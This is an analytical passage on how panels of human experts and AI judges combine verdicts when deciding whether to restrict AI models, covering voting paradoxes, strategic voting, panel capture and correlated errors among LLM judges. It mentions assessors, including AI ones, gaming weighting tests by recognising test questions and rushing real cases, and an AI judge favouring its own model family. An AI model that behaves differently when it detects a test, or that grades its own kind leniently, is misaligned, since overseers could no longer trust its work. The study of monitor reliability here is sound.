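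More test questions help to distinguish assessors who are closer in competence. With 100 questions instead of 20, the assessor with competence 0.7 would outscore the one with 0.8 only about 4% of the time. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 data series, the second-placed method learned its weights by finding which forecasting methods suited which kinds of series. Few panels will ever have that much data, and even a large set of test questions is useful only if it requires the same skill as the panel's real work.

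Skill must also last long enough for the organiser to use it. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered similar kinds of question from one year to the next, and their ranking was fairly stable. Stock and Watson's predictors worked well in some countries and periods and badly in others, so a good recent record did little to predict later accuracy. This problem is acute for AI assessors, because a developer may replace a model within months, and its successor can have different strengths and weaknesses.

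*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) suggests treating assessors as equally skilled by default when the evidence does not show a difference in skill between them. It also proves that if they are equally skilled, the best fixed weights are those that maximise the expected disagreement within the pool. If nine assessors have the same test scores but five are versions of the same language model, an organiser would therefore have a reason to give each of those five less weight than each of the others.

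## Decisions that rest on several linked questions

A panel can contradict itself only when it answers more than one question, as regulatory decisions often require. Suppose a regulator will restrict an AI model if and only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail. Three assessors accept this rule and give the following verdicts.

| Assessor | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards fail? | Restrict the model? |
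|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's majority judgements are inconsistent even though each assessor's are consistent, because majorities affirm both conditions but a majority opposes the restriction that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) cites a real example from the US Supreme Court, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, where one of the linked questions was whether a confession had been coerced.

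Panels that estimate quantities can contradict themselves too. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. The median estimates of the first two multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians leads to the same kind of inconsistency.

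### The List–Pettit theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that the assessors might hold, as long as each assessor is consistent.
- It treats all assessors alike, so it makes no difference who gave which verdicts.
- It treats all questions alike. The panel's answer to a question depends only on the verdicts on that question, and in the same way for every question.
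- The panel's answers are complete and consistent, and the panel accepts whatever follows logically from them.

The proof is short for three assessors. If a rule treats all assessors alike and all questions alike, the panel's verdict on a statement can depend only on how many assessors support it. In the table, three statements have two supporters each: the model has the capability, its safeguards fail, and it should not be restricted. The panel must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the panel would then restrict the model while denying both of the conditions for doing so. To extend the proof to larger odd-sized panels, List and Pettit add pairs of assessors, one of whom says yes to everything and the other no to everything.

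Every way of avoiding this problem gives up one of the requirements. One option is to require a supermajority and leave some questions open. With three linked questions, a threshold above two thirds rules out contradictions. But if nine independent assessors each have competence 0.8 and each finding needs seven votes, the panel will leave at least one of the two conditions undecided 45% of the time.

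Another option is to let the assessors talk until their views are closer together. Majority answers are consistent if the assessors can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. However, discussion can also spread errors through the panel.

### Why unequal weights don't help

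Giving assessors different weights drops the second condition, but this rarely solves the problem. In the earlier panel, the two strong assessors have a weight of 2 each and the three weak ones have a weight of 1 each, so a majority is at least four of the total weight of seven.

| Assessors | Combined weight | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards fail? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strong assessor | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
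| Second strong assessor | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Three weak assessors | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Weight in favour | | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The panel again affirms both conditions but opposes restriction. This contradiction can't arise in the earlier panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, because the first assessor always outvotes the other two. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List reports the general result that if a rule meets the other conditions, one assessor must decide everything.

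A rule could also make "yes" harder to reach than "no". *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (Miyashita, 2017) shows that this helps only in an extreme form. When both conditions matter, voting on the conditions is guaranteed to give the same result as voting on the conclusion only if one assessor decides, or if every member of a fixed group must say yes. In the earlier panel of nine, a unanimity rule missed 87% of dangerous models.

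### Voting by condition and voting on the conclusion

The more practical approach is to treat the questions differently. In *voting by condition*, the panel takes a majority vote on each condition and restricts the model if both pass. In *voting on the conclusion*, each assessor decides privately whether the model should be restricted, and the panel votes only on that. Neither procedure can produce a contradiction, but they lead to opposite decisions on the verdicts in the first table.

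Suppose both conditions hold, and three assessors have competence 0.8 on each condition, with all their errors independent. A majority is then right about any one condition 89.6% of the time. Voting by condition correctly restricts the model when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.896 × 0.896, or about 80%. In a vote on the conclusion, an assessor supports restriction only after getting both conditions right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so a majority correctly supports restriction about 70% of the time.

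If only one condition holds, an assessor wrongly supports restriction when they are right about that condition and wrong about the other, which happens 16% of the time. At least two of the three assessors make this mistake together 7% of the time, whereas voting on each condition separately leads to a wrong restriction 9% of the time.

| Conditions that hold | Right decision | Voting by condition is right | Voting on the conclusion is right | The procedures disagree |
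|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Restrict | 80.3% | 70.5% | 9.8% |
| Only one | Don't restrict | 90.7% | 93.1% | 2.5% |
| Neither | Don't restrict | 98.9% | 99.5% | 0.6% |

With three assessors, the procedures disagree only when the verdicts form the pattern in the first table. That pattern is four times as likely when both conditions hold as when only one does. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compare the error rates in these two cases and find that voting by condition is better unless a needless restriction is considered more than four times as bad as a missed one. In larger panels with the same competence, that ratio would have to be even higher for the other procedure to be better.

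The better method also depends on how often the conditions hold. Suppose each condition holds in the same share of cases, independently of the other, and a missed restriction is as bad as a needless one. Voting by condition is then more accurate if that share is above 38%. If each condition holds in only one case in ten, voting by condition is better only when a missed restriction is at least about ten times as bad as a needless one. That ratio seems reasonable for severe AI risks.

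### Right reasons, weak assessors and long lists

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, distinguish between reaching the right decision for the right reasons and reaching it for any reasons. An assessor who wrongly thinks that a harmless model is dangerous and that its broken safeguards work will still correctly oppose restriction. If only one condition holds, voting on the conclusion gives the right answer 93% of the time, but a majority of the assessors is right about both conditions only 70% of the time. If the panel votes on each condition separately, it is right about both 80% of the time.

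Voting by condition is never worse by this stricter standard. If most assessors are right about both conditions, a majority must be right about each, but the reverse doesn't follow. If only the outcome matters, voting by condition is still usually better. A short version of the paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, describes the exceptions: small panels, weak assessors, and conditions that seldom hold.

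The difference grows with the size of the panel. An assessor with competence 0.65 on each condition is right about both 42% of the time. If both conditions hold, nine such assessors correctly restrict the model 69% of the time when they vote by condition, and 32% of the time when they vote on the conclusion. As the panel grows, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, shows that if both conditions hold, a growing panel becomes almost certain to face the dilemma when competence is above 0.5 but below √0.5, or about 0.71. Above 0.71, the probability of the dilemma approaches zero as the panel grows, and both procedures become reliable.

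The limit rises to 0.79 for three conditions and 0.84 for four, so even good assessors can fall below it when a rule has many conditions. Suppose a restriction depends on four conditions, all of which hold, and nine assessors each have competence 0.8 on every condition. Voting on each condition separately correctly imposes the restriction 92% of the time, while voting directly on the conclusion does so only 29% of the time.

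These figures are based on the assumption that an assessor's errors on different conditions are independent, which is doubtful if the same test report covers both conditions. In the extreme case, where each assessor is right about everything or wrong about everything, the two procedures always give the same result.

It is hard to say how often real panels face the dilemma. An earlier version of List's paper, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), calculates that if all four combinations of answers to two conditions are equally likely, the dilemma occurs in 9% of votes among three people and 25% of votes in very large groups. But small changes in those likelihoods can greatly change how often it occurs. In a group of 1,001, it occurs 74% of the time if each member has a 49% chance of affirming both conditions, but 26% of the time if that chance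 is 51%. In both cases, each member has a 20% chance of affirming only the first condition and a 20% chance of affirming only the second. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls the dilemma's practical importance unclear.

### When the conclusion is easier to judge

Voting by condition does badly when assessors can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. List gives the example of a space agency's experts, who may sense that a shuttle is unsafe without knowing which component is faulty. If they each suspect a different component, a majority will clear each component and the shuttle will fly.

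The same could happen to a panel that looks for five possible dangers in a model, any one of which would justify restricting it. Suppose one danger is real and each of nine assessors names at most one danger, with a 40% chance of naming the real one and a 10% chance of naming each of the other four. If the panel votes on the conclusion, each assessor has an 80% chance of supporting restriction, and the panel restricts the model 98% of the time. If the panel votes on each danger separately, it restricts the model only 27% of the time.

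This example also differs in that any one danger is enough for a restriction, whereas the first rule required both conditions. Voting by condition leads to restriction at least as often as voting on the conclusion when every condition is required, and at most as often when any one is enough. Miyashita proves that this holds for weighted votes too, whatever the assessors' competence and however their errors are related. A regulator who mainly fears missing a danger therefore has a reason to have assessors vote by condition under an "and" rule and on the conclusion under an "or" rule.

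### Decisions that must give reasons

Voting only on the conclusion can be awkward for panels that have to explain their decisions, as the EU's scientific panel on AI must when it raises an alert. The panel in the first table would decline to restrict the model but could give no reason that a majority accepts, because most of its members think the capability exists and most think the safeguards fail. Voting by condition produces a finding on each point. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that this lets people contest a decision by challenging its premises. A developer could dispute the finding on capability, or repair the safeguards and ask for a new vote on them alone.

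The case for voting on the conclusion is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, some for scientific reasons, some for religious reasons and some for economic ones. No single reason has majority support, so voting on the reasons would defeat a policy that everyone wants. An AI panel in this position could truthfully report that most members found at least one serious danger, and say how many named each. This explains less and gives the developer less idea of what to fix, but it may be the best explanation available when the dangers are hard to tell apart.

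Voting by condition can even produce a decision that every assessor opposes. Suppose restricting the model also requires a third condition, that no milder measure would be enough, and each of three assessors rejects a different condition. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel restricts the model even though all three assessors oppose doing so. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

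Such a decision is not necessarily wrong, though it would be hard to defend in public. If each assessor has competence 0.8 and each condition had a 50% chance of holding before the vote, a 2–1 vote that a condition holds makes it 80% likely to hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The unanimous opposition is weak evidence because each assessor objects over a condition that the other two think holds.

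Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the result of voting by condition can also depend on how finely the organiser divides the questions. Suppose safeguards fail if users can get around them or if thieves can steal the model. One assessor believes only that users can get around them, another believes only that thieves can steal the model, and a third believes neither. A majority says that the safeguards fail, but separate votes on the two routes would reject each by two to one. The organiser should therefore settle the list of questions before seeing any verdicts.

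Taking a simple majority on each condition also discards the margin of each vote. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2004) considers a version of voting by condition that takes the margins into account. One way to do this is to turn each vote into a probability that the condition holds, then multiply the probabilities. With nine independent assessors of competence 0.8, and each condition equally likely to hold or not beforehand, two 5–4 votes make it 64% likely that both conditions hold. If the vote on safeguards is 9–0 instead, the probability is 80%. A regulator who thinks a needless restriction is three times as bad as a missed one should restrict the model only if the probability is above 75%, as it is in the second case but not the first. The panel can still publish its vote on each condition as the reason for the decision.

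## Influence, incentives and strategic voting

An assessor's weight does not show how often their verdict can change the panel's decision. Suppose three assessors have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and an alert needs a total of 51. The assessor with weight 50 can't raise an alert alone but can do so with either colleague's support. The other two can't raise one together, because their weights total only 50. The assessors with weights 49 and 1 therefore have equal influence on this panel.

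The *Banzhaf index* measures this kind of influence. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which a given member's own vote decides the result. In a panel of *n*, the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so

$$\beta_i=\frac{\text{number of combinations in which } i \text{ is decisive}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

In the panel of three, each assessor faces four possible combinations of the other two's answers. The assessor with weight 1 is decisive only when the one with 50 says "alert" and the one with 49 says "no alert". The assessor with 49 is decisive only when the one with 50 says "alert" and the one with 1 says "no alert". The assessor with 50 is decisive unless both colleagues say "no alert". Raising the threshold from 51 to 52 changes everyone's influence, because weights of 50 and 1 together no longer reach it.

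| Weight | Index with a threshold of 51 | Index with a threshold of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 49 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

Like the assessor, Luxembourg had an index of zero in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Decisions on a proposal from the European Commission generally needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other countries' votes in favour came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

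*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that this textbook example leaves out a good deal. Weighted votes without a Commission proposal also needed the support of four of the six states, so Luxembourg was decisive in one of the 32 possible combinations of the other states' votes, with the three large states in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands against. Alliances could matter more. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg decided their position by majority vote among themselves and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's index would rise from zero to 3/16, the same as each of its partners'.

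In the earlier panel of two strong and three weak assessors, a strong assessor has more than five times the log-odds weight of a weak one, but an index only twice as high (1/2 against 1/4). The index reflects only the voting rule, because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. With the assessors' actual competences of 0.9 and 0.6, a strong one is decisive in 38% of cases and a weak one in 9%.

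### Why an assessor might vote against the evidence

So far, we have assumed that every assessor votes according to their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that this can be irrational even if all the assessors want the same outcome. A vote changes the result only when the other votes leave it undecided, so a rational assessor should ask what the others must have seen to vote that way.

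Suppose a regulation sets the threshold at three votes for the panel of nine with competence 0.8 and a 10% base rate of danger, but all nine assessors think a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which would make four votes the best threshold. An assessor whose evidence points to danger is decisive only if exactly two of the other eight vote "alert". If the others vote on their evidence, the panel then has three signs of danger and six of safety, and the odds of danger are 1 to 576. Those odds are too low to justify an alert at this cost ratio, so the assessor should vote "no alert". But if all nine reason this way, nobody ever votes "alert".

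When assessors are equally competent, voting on one's own evidence is rational exactly when the threshold is the best one for the panel. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that this no longer holds if competence varies but votes have equal weight. In one of their examples, a panel consists of an expert who is always right and a colleague who is nearly always right, and a tie goes to the answer that was more probable beforehand. The colleague does best by ignoring the evidence and always voting for the less probable answer. The expert's vote then decides every case, because it creates either a majority for the less probable answer or a tie, which goes to the more probable one.

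With the best weights and threshold, no single member can improve the result by voting against their own evidence. Besides improving accuracy, performance weights therefore remove a reason for weaker assessors to vote that way. Strategic voting also need not be harmful. According to McLennan's *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, whenever voters with a common interest would do well by voting on their own evidence, there is also an equilibrium in which strategic voters do well. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no voter can improve on by changing only their own. However, members still have to find the equilibrium that produces good results.

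### Unanimous juries

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a model in which strategic voting undermines the protection that a unanimity rule for conviction seems to give innocent defendants. In one example, twelve jurors each have evidence that is right 80% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. All the jurors think convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

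1. Consider a juror whose evidence points to innocence. Their vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict, since otherwise the jury acquits anyway.
2. If those eleven are voting on their evidence, there are eleven signs of guilt against one of innocence. The odds of guilt are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict.
3. If every juror always voted to convict, however, the other eleven votes would carry no information, and the juror should go back to relying on their own evidence.
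4. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors who see evidence of guilt vote to convict, and those who see evidence of innocence vote to convict with some probability σ.

The right σ makes a juror with evidence of innocence indifferent between the two votes. The expected harm from acquitting a guilty defendant must equal the expected harm from convicting an innocent one:

$$0.2\,(0.8+0.2\sigma)^{11}=9\times0.8\,(0.2+0.8\sigma)^{11}$$

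The solution is σ = 0.58, so jurors vote against evidence of innocence more often than not.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone votes on their evidence | 1 in 244 million | 93.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| Seven votes out of twelve | 0.4% | 1.9% |

When jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity produces more errors of both kinds than requiring a bare majority. With a bare majority of seven votes, jurors in this example have no reason to vote against their evidence. Under unanimity, the rate of wrongful convictions rises with jury size, from 0.4% with four jurors to 0.7% with twelve and 0.8% in a very large jury, because each juror relies more heavily on the others.

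An AI regulator could create the same problem by requiring every assessor to sign off on a release. This is the one-vote threshold for an alert, under which the panel of nine misses only one dangerous model in two million if everyone votes on their evidence. But an assessor who sees signs of danger can reason that an objection matters only if all eight colleagues have cleared the model, in which case the model is almost certainly safe. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, assessors with evidence of danger sign off anyway 63% of the time in equilibrium. The panel then misses 4.3% of dangerous models and still blocks half of the safe ones. With a threshold of five votes, it would miss 2.0% of dangerous models and block 2.0% of safe ones.

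### What people do in experiments

Few real jurors work out an equilibrium, but some may sense that a lone objection is probably mistaken. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) studied how people in groups of three or six voted in a laboratory version of the jury's problem. They varied whether a "conviction" needed a majority or unanimity, and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted to "convict" when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

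The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, whereas the theory predicted more. This is less surprising given that the result under unanimity is extremely sensitive to how often people vote strategically. In the twelve-person example, if jurors voted to convict despite evidence of innocence 40% of the time instead of 58%, wrongful convictions would fall from 0.7% to 0.04%. The experiment is good evidence that unanimity distorts individual votes, but not that it leads to more wrongful convictions.

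### Talking before the vote

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model vote without conferring, which critics considered its main weakness. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that, under general conditions, voting on one's evidence is an equilibrium if jurors can communicate or if a split jury leads to a mistrial. Under these conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

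Before voting, members can hold a secret, non-binding straw poll in which they report what their evidence suggests and then see the totals. If everyone would make the same decision given the same evidence, nobody has a reason to lie in the poll. The real vote is then unanimous whatever the threshold.

The argument is weaker if members disagree about how much evidence is enough. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) consider a jury of three in which cautious members want to convict only if all three pieces of evidence point to guilt, while the others need only one. Under unanimity, a less cautious juror who sees evidence of innocence has a reason to report guilt in the straw poll. The lie can change the result only if the other two have both seen evidence of guilt and it persuades a cautious one to convict, which is the result the lying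 juror wants. The lie also carries no risk, because the juror can still block any conviction in the real vote.

Under majority rule, the same lie could lead to a conviction nobody would want, if the other two jurors are also less cautious and have both seen evidence of innocence. When jurors don't know how cautious the others are, this risk can keep them truthful. If evidence is right 80% of the time, all three tell the truth when each colleague has a 36% to 64% chance of being cautious. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that uncertainty about colleagues' preferences can't secure full honesty under unanimity. They also conclude that making panel members announce their leanings before a discussion can discourage them from sharing what they know.

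Some theorists have argued that the voting rule hardly matters after enough discussion. *Deliberative voting* proves that, once jurors deliberate, all the rules it considers except unanimity allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* objects that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way after the discussion. If eight of nine members are going to vote "no alert", the ninth can't change the result by disagreeing and might as well join them. The theoretical equivalence is therefore a weak reason for an organiser to neglect the choice of threshold.

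The experimental evidence is more favourable to discussion than the theory is. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two thirds and unanimity in groups with shared and with conflicting interests. Without deliberation, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, as theory predicts. Deliberation greatly reduced the differences and improved outcomes under every rule. Another experiment, *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, found little lying overall because most participants were naive and told the truth. The sophisticated participants lied consistently, and an expert panel may have a larger share of them.

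### Manipulating the weights

An assessor who wants influence as well as the right answer may try to change the weights. This is easiest when assessors rate each other. Suppose three assessors all have competence 0.8, and each one's weight is the log-odds of the average rating from the other two. If they rate each other accurately, their weights are equal and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them rates both colleagues at 0.5, the colleagues' average ratings fall to 0.65 and their weights to 0.62 each. The dishonest rater keeps a weight of 1.39, which is enough to outvote the other two and decide every case, so accuracy falls to 80%. If all three rate their colleagues at 0.5, all the weights fall to zero.

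Using the median rating instead of the average makes it harder for hostile assessors to lower a colleague's rating. In a panel of nine, each assessor receives eight ratings, and up to three hostile ones would leave a median of 0.8 unchanged. Scoring assessors on test questions is safer still, since colleagues' opinions don't affect the score.

But assessors can game tests too, by working hard on the questions that determine their weight and then rushing the real cases. Suppose one of the two strong assessors in the panel of five scores 0.9 on the test but has a competence of only 0.6 on real cases. The organiser expects the panel to be right 92.7% of the time, but it is right only 81.2% of the time. The organiser would do better to follow the other strong assessor alone, who is right 90% of the time.

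The organiser can make this strategy risky by hiding test questions among the real cases. If the organiser reviews anyone who gets fewer than 16 of 20 hidden questions right, an assessor whose competence has slipped to 0.6 has a 95% chance of being reviewed, against 4% for one still at 0.9. This works only if assessors can't tell the test questions from the real cases. Both human and AI assessors could recognise test questions that are old or unusually tidy.

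### How many members an outsider must win over

A developer who wants to avoid an alert might try to bribe, pressure or befriend panel members, which conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent. As with faulty sensors, if an alert needs *k* votes out of *n*, the developer must control *n* − *k* + 1 members to be certain of blocking it, and a competitor who wants a false alert must control *k* to be certain of getting one. The table gives both numbers for the panel of nine with competence 0.8, and shows the effect of two captured members who always vote "no alert".

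| Votes needed for an alert | Members needed to block every alert | Members needed to force one | Dangerous models missed, none captured | Missed, two captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 8.6% | 42.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 86.6% | 100% |

A developer can benefit from capturing panel members even if doing so doesn't guarantee a miss. With a threshold of five, two captured members multiply the miss rate by more than seven. A low threshold protects much better against a developer's influence but makes false alerts easier to arrange. The developer under review usually has the most to gain from influencing the panel, which is another argument for a low threshold, although a regulator should also consider who would profit from delaying a rival.

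Unequal weights make a panel easier to capture. In the panel of five, an outsider who controls the two strong assessors can block every alert, whereas with equal votes they would need to control three members. If the best rule is to follow one expert, the outsider has to win over only that person.

### Fairness and bounded weights

Many people also object to unequal weights on principle. In a democracy, giving educated citizens more votes would violate political equality, and whoever chose the test of competence could choose one that favoured their own side. The first objection doesn't apply to an oversight panel, because its members have no right to an equal say in whether a model is dangerous. People affected by the model have a stronger claim to an accurate decision. The second objection still applies, because a test mostly about software could reduce the influence of the panel's biologists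 in a case about pathogens.

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a way to weight votes while limiting these dangers. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the topic of the vote, and their peers screen the questions for relevance, accuracy and bias. Each participant then answers a short random selection of the questions, excluding any they wrote or reviewed. The answers determine each participant's weight for that decision only, so nobody gains permanently higher status.

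A right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts 1/(*q* − 1), where *q* is the number of options, so random guessing scores zero on average. On a test of ten four-option questions, seven right answers and three wrong ones give 7 − 3 × 1/3 = 6. Scores below a set positive minimum are raised to that minimum, and the highest possible score is the number of questions. If weights are proportional to scores and the minimum is 1, no participant in the ten-question test can have more than ten times the weight of another.

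Manfredi also offers a log-odds version, but it gives a negative weight to anyone who scores below half the maximum, so that person's vote would count against the option they chose. This would happen to someone who answered five of the ten questions correctly, for a score of 3.3, even though a guesser would get only half as many right. The proportional version keeps every weight positive, so it is the better choice if the aim is to leave everyone some influence.

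In Manfredi's calculations for 501 voters and ten test questions, weighting helps most when average competence is close to one half and an informed minority could correct the rest. The gains are modest when most voters are about equally competent. The calculations assume independent errors, sincere votes and a test that measures the skill needed for the real vote. No experiment has tested the scheme.

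Capping the weights often reduces accuracy only slightly. In the panel of five, weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 lead to the same decisions as the log-odds weights, so a cap of two to one would not reduce accuracy at all. But in the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, any cap below two to one lets the two weaker members overrule the expert, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 79.2%. The benefit is that an outsider would have to win over two members instead of one to control the result.

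## Panels of AI models, alone and with human experts

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other language models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses for these judges: comparing models, filtering training data, rewarding a model during training, and monitoring what a model does. The judge usually gets a transcript and one requirement, and decides whether the transcript meets it.

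In one example, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but quotes the rule. The human labellers failed the assistant, but the AI judge passed it for keeping its instructions private, because it had refused to reveal the key.

The best single AI judges are about as accurate as individual people at deciding whether a transcript meets a requirement. On transcripts of coding work, the top model scored 89.4% (averaged over requirements that the transcript met and requirements it didn't), and the human labellers scored 90.5%. Panels combine models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

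### Nine judges with about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested that hope in May 2026 with nine models from seven families as judges. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. 100 people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges also answered a second set of questions like these, chose the more likely of two explanations for an event, and chose the better of two chatbot replies. Each task had 1,000 items.

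| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better reply | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation that drew each judge's vote separately, using that judge's error rates on items of similar difficulty, and then took the majority. On the first task, the real panel fell 22 points short of this prediction. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, but the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss items that are easy for people and hard for every model.

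The panel beat its best judge only on the first task, by 0.2 points, though relying on that judge alone would require knowing in advance which one was best. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first task and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two models from OpenAI had a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the question made almost no difference either. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

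Groups of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three tasks with human labels. The comparison favours the human groups because the most common human answer is defined as correct, so there can be no items on which nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer.

The study also tried three ways of weighting the judges:

- Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no correct answers, closed 10.5% of the gap on the explanation task but did worse than simple majority on the first.
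- Weights proportional to accuracy, set with the help of the correct answers, added 0.2 points on the first task and nothing on the others.
- Weights that also took account of the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on the chatbot replies but did worse than simple majority on the explanations.

The study therefore reports that stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. It attributes this to the correlations, but weighting could have made little difference on the first task anyway, because the judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%. With log-odds weights for a question with three answers, no smaller group of these judges could outvote a larger one, so the weights could only have broken ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. The result provides little evidence about panels whose members differ widely in skill.

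This is even weaker evidence about judgements of dangerous capabilities. Deciding whether one sentence implies another takes a few seconds and no outside evidence, whereas an assessor of a frontier model might read a long report on what the model did in a laboratory exercise. Errors in such assessments could be more correlated if every judge relies on the same report, or less correlated if a demonstration makes the answer clear. The sentence tasks also include many items on which people disagree, so an answer counted as an error may be a defensible reading. Such items can't fully explain the low numbers of effective votes, since the chatbot replies had fixed correct answers and produced the fewest.

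In a seemingly more encouraging result, Peng and colleagues found that three of the best judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. But if two judges each err on 10% of cases and share a fifth of their combined errors, they both err on 3.3% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.26, and nine such judges would have about three effective votes.

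The judges in that study also erred in different directions. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. An organiser could allow for this by weighting each judge's "pass" and "fail" votes separately.

A permissive judge can seriously weaken a safety panel. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three AI judges graded 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted conversations, some with users at risk of self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8% of the messages in crisis situations as failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 9.7%. Gemini also scored messages from its own model family almost one point higher than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

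An equal-weight average carries part of Gemini's leniency into every score. If a single flag sent a message to a person, a lenient judge could not cancel the other judges' warnings. The evidence that Gemini was too lenient is only suggestive, because it comes from one psychologist, who helped design the test. Gemini's low flag rate doesn't depend on the psychologist's judgement, though, and an organiser can check for an unusually low flag rate without knowing any correct answers.

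### Asking one model several times

A cheaper kind of panel consists of one model's repeated answers to the same question. The answers vary because language models generate text partly at random. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote improved accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes.

The gain stops there because voting only removes the random part of the judge's error. Suppose an AI judge has a 30% chance of saying "alert" each time it looks at a certain dangerous model. A majority of nine votes would catch the danger only 10% of the time. On a model where the chance is 70%, a majority of nine would catch it 90% of the time. Majority voting therefore makes the judge more consistent, whether it is usually right or usually wrong about a model. A threshold of one vote in nine would catch the first model 96% of the time, but it would also raise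 many more false alarms.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one model with answers from a panel of different models, using questions from a hard multiple-choice test. Errors in repeated answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, while errors from six different models of similar accuracy had an average correlation of 0.42. When each method used three votes, the mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On a mathematics test, where errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, the mixed panel's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

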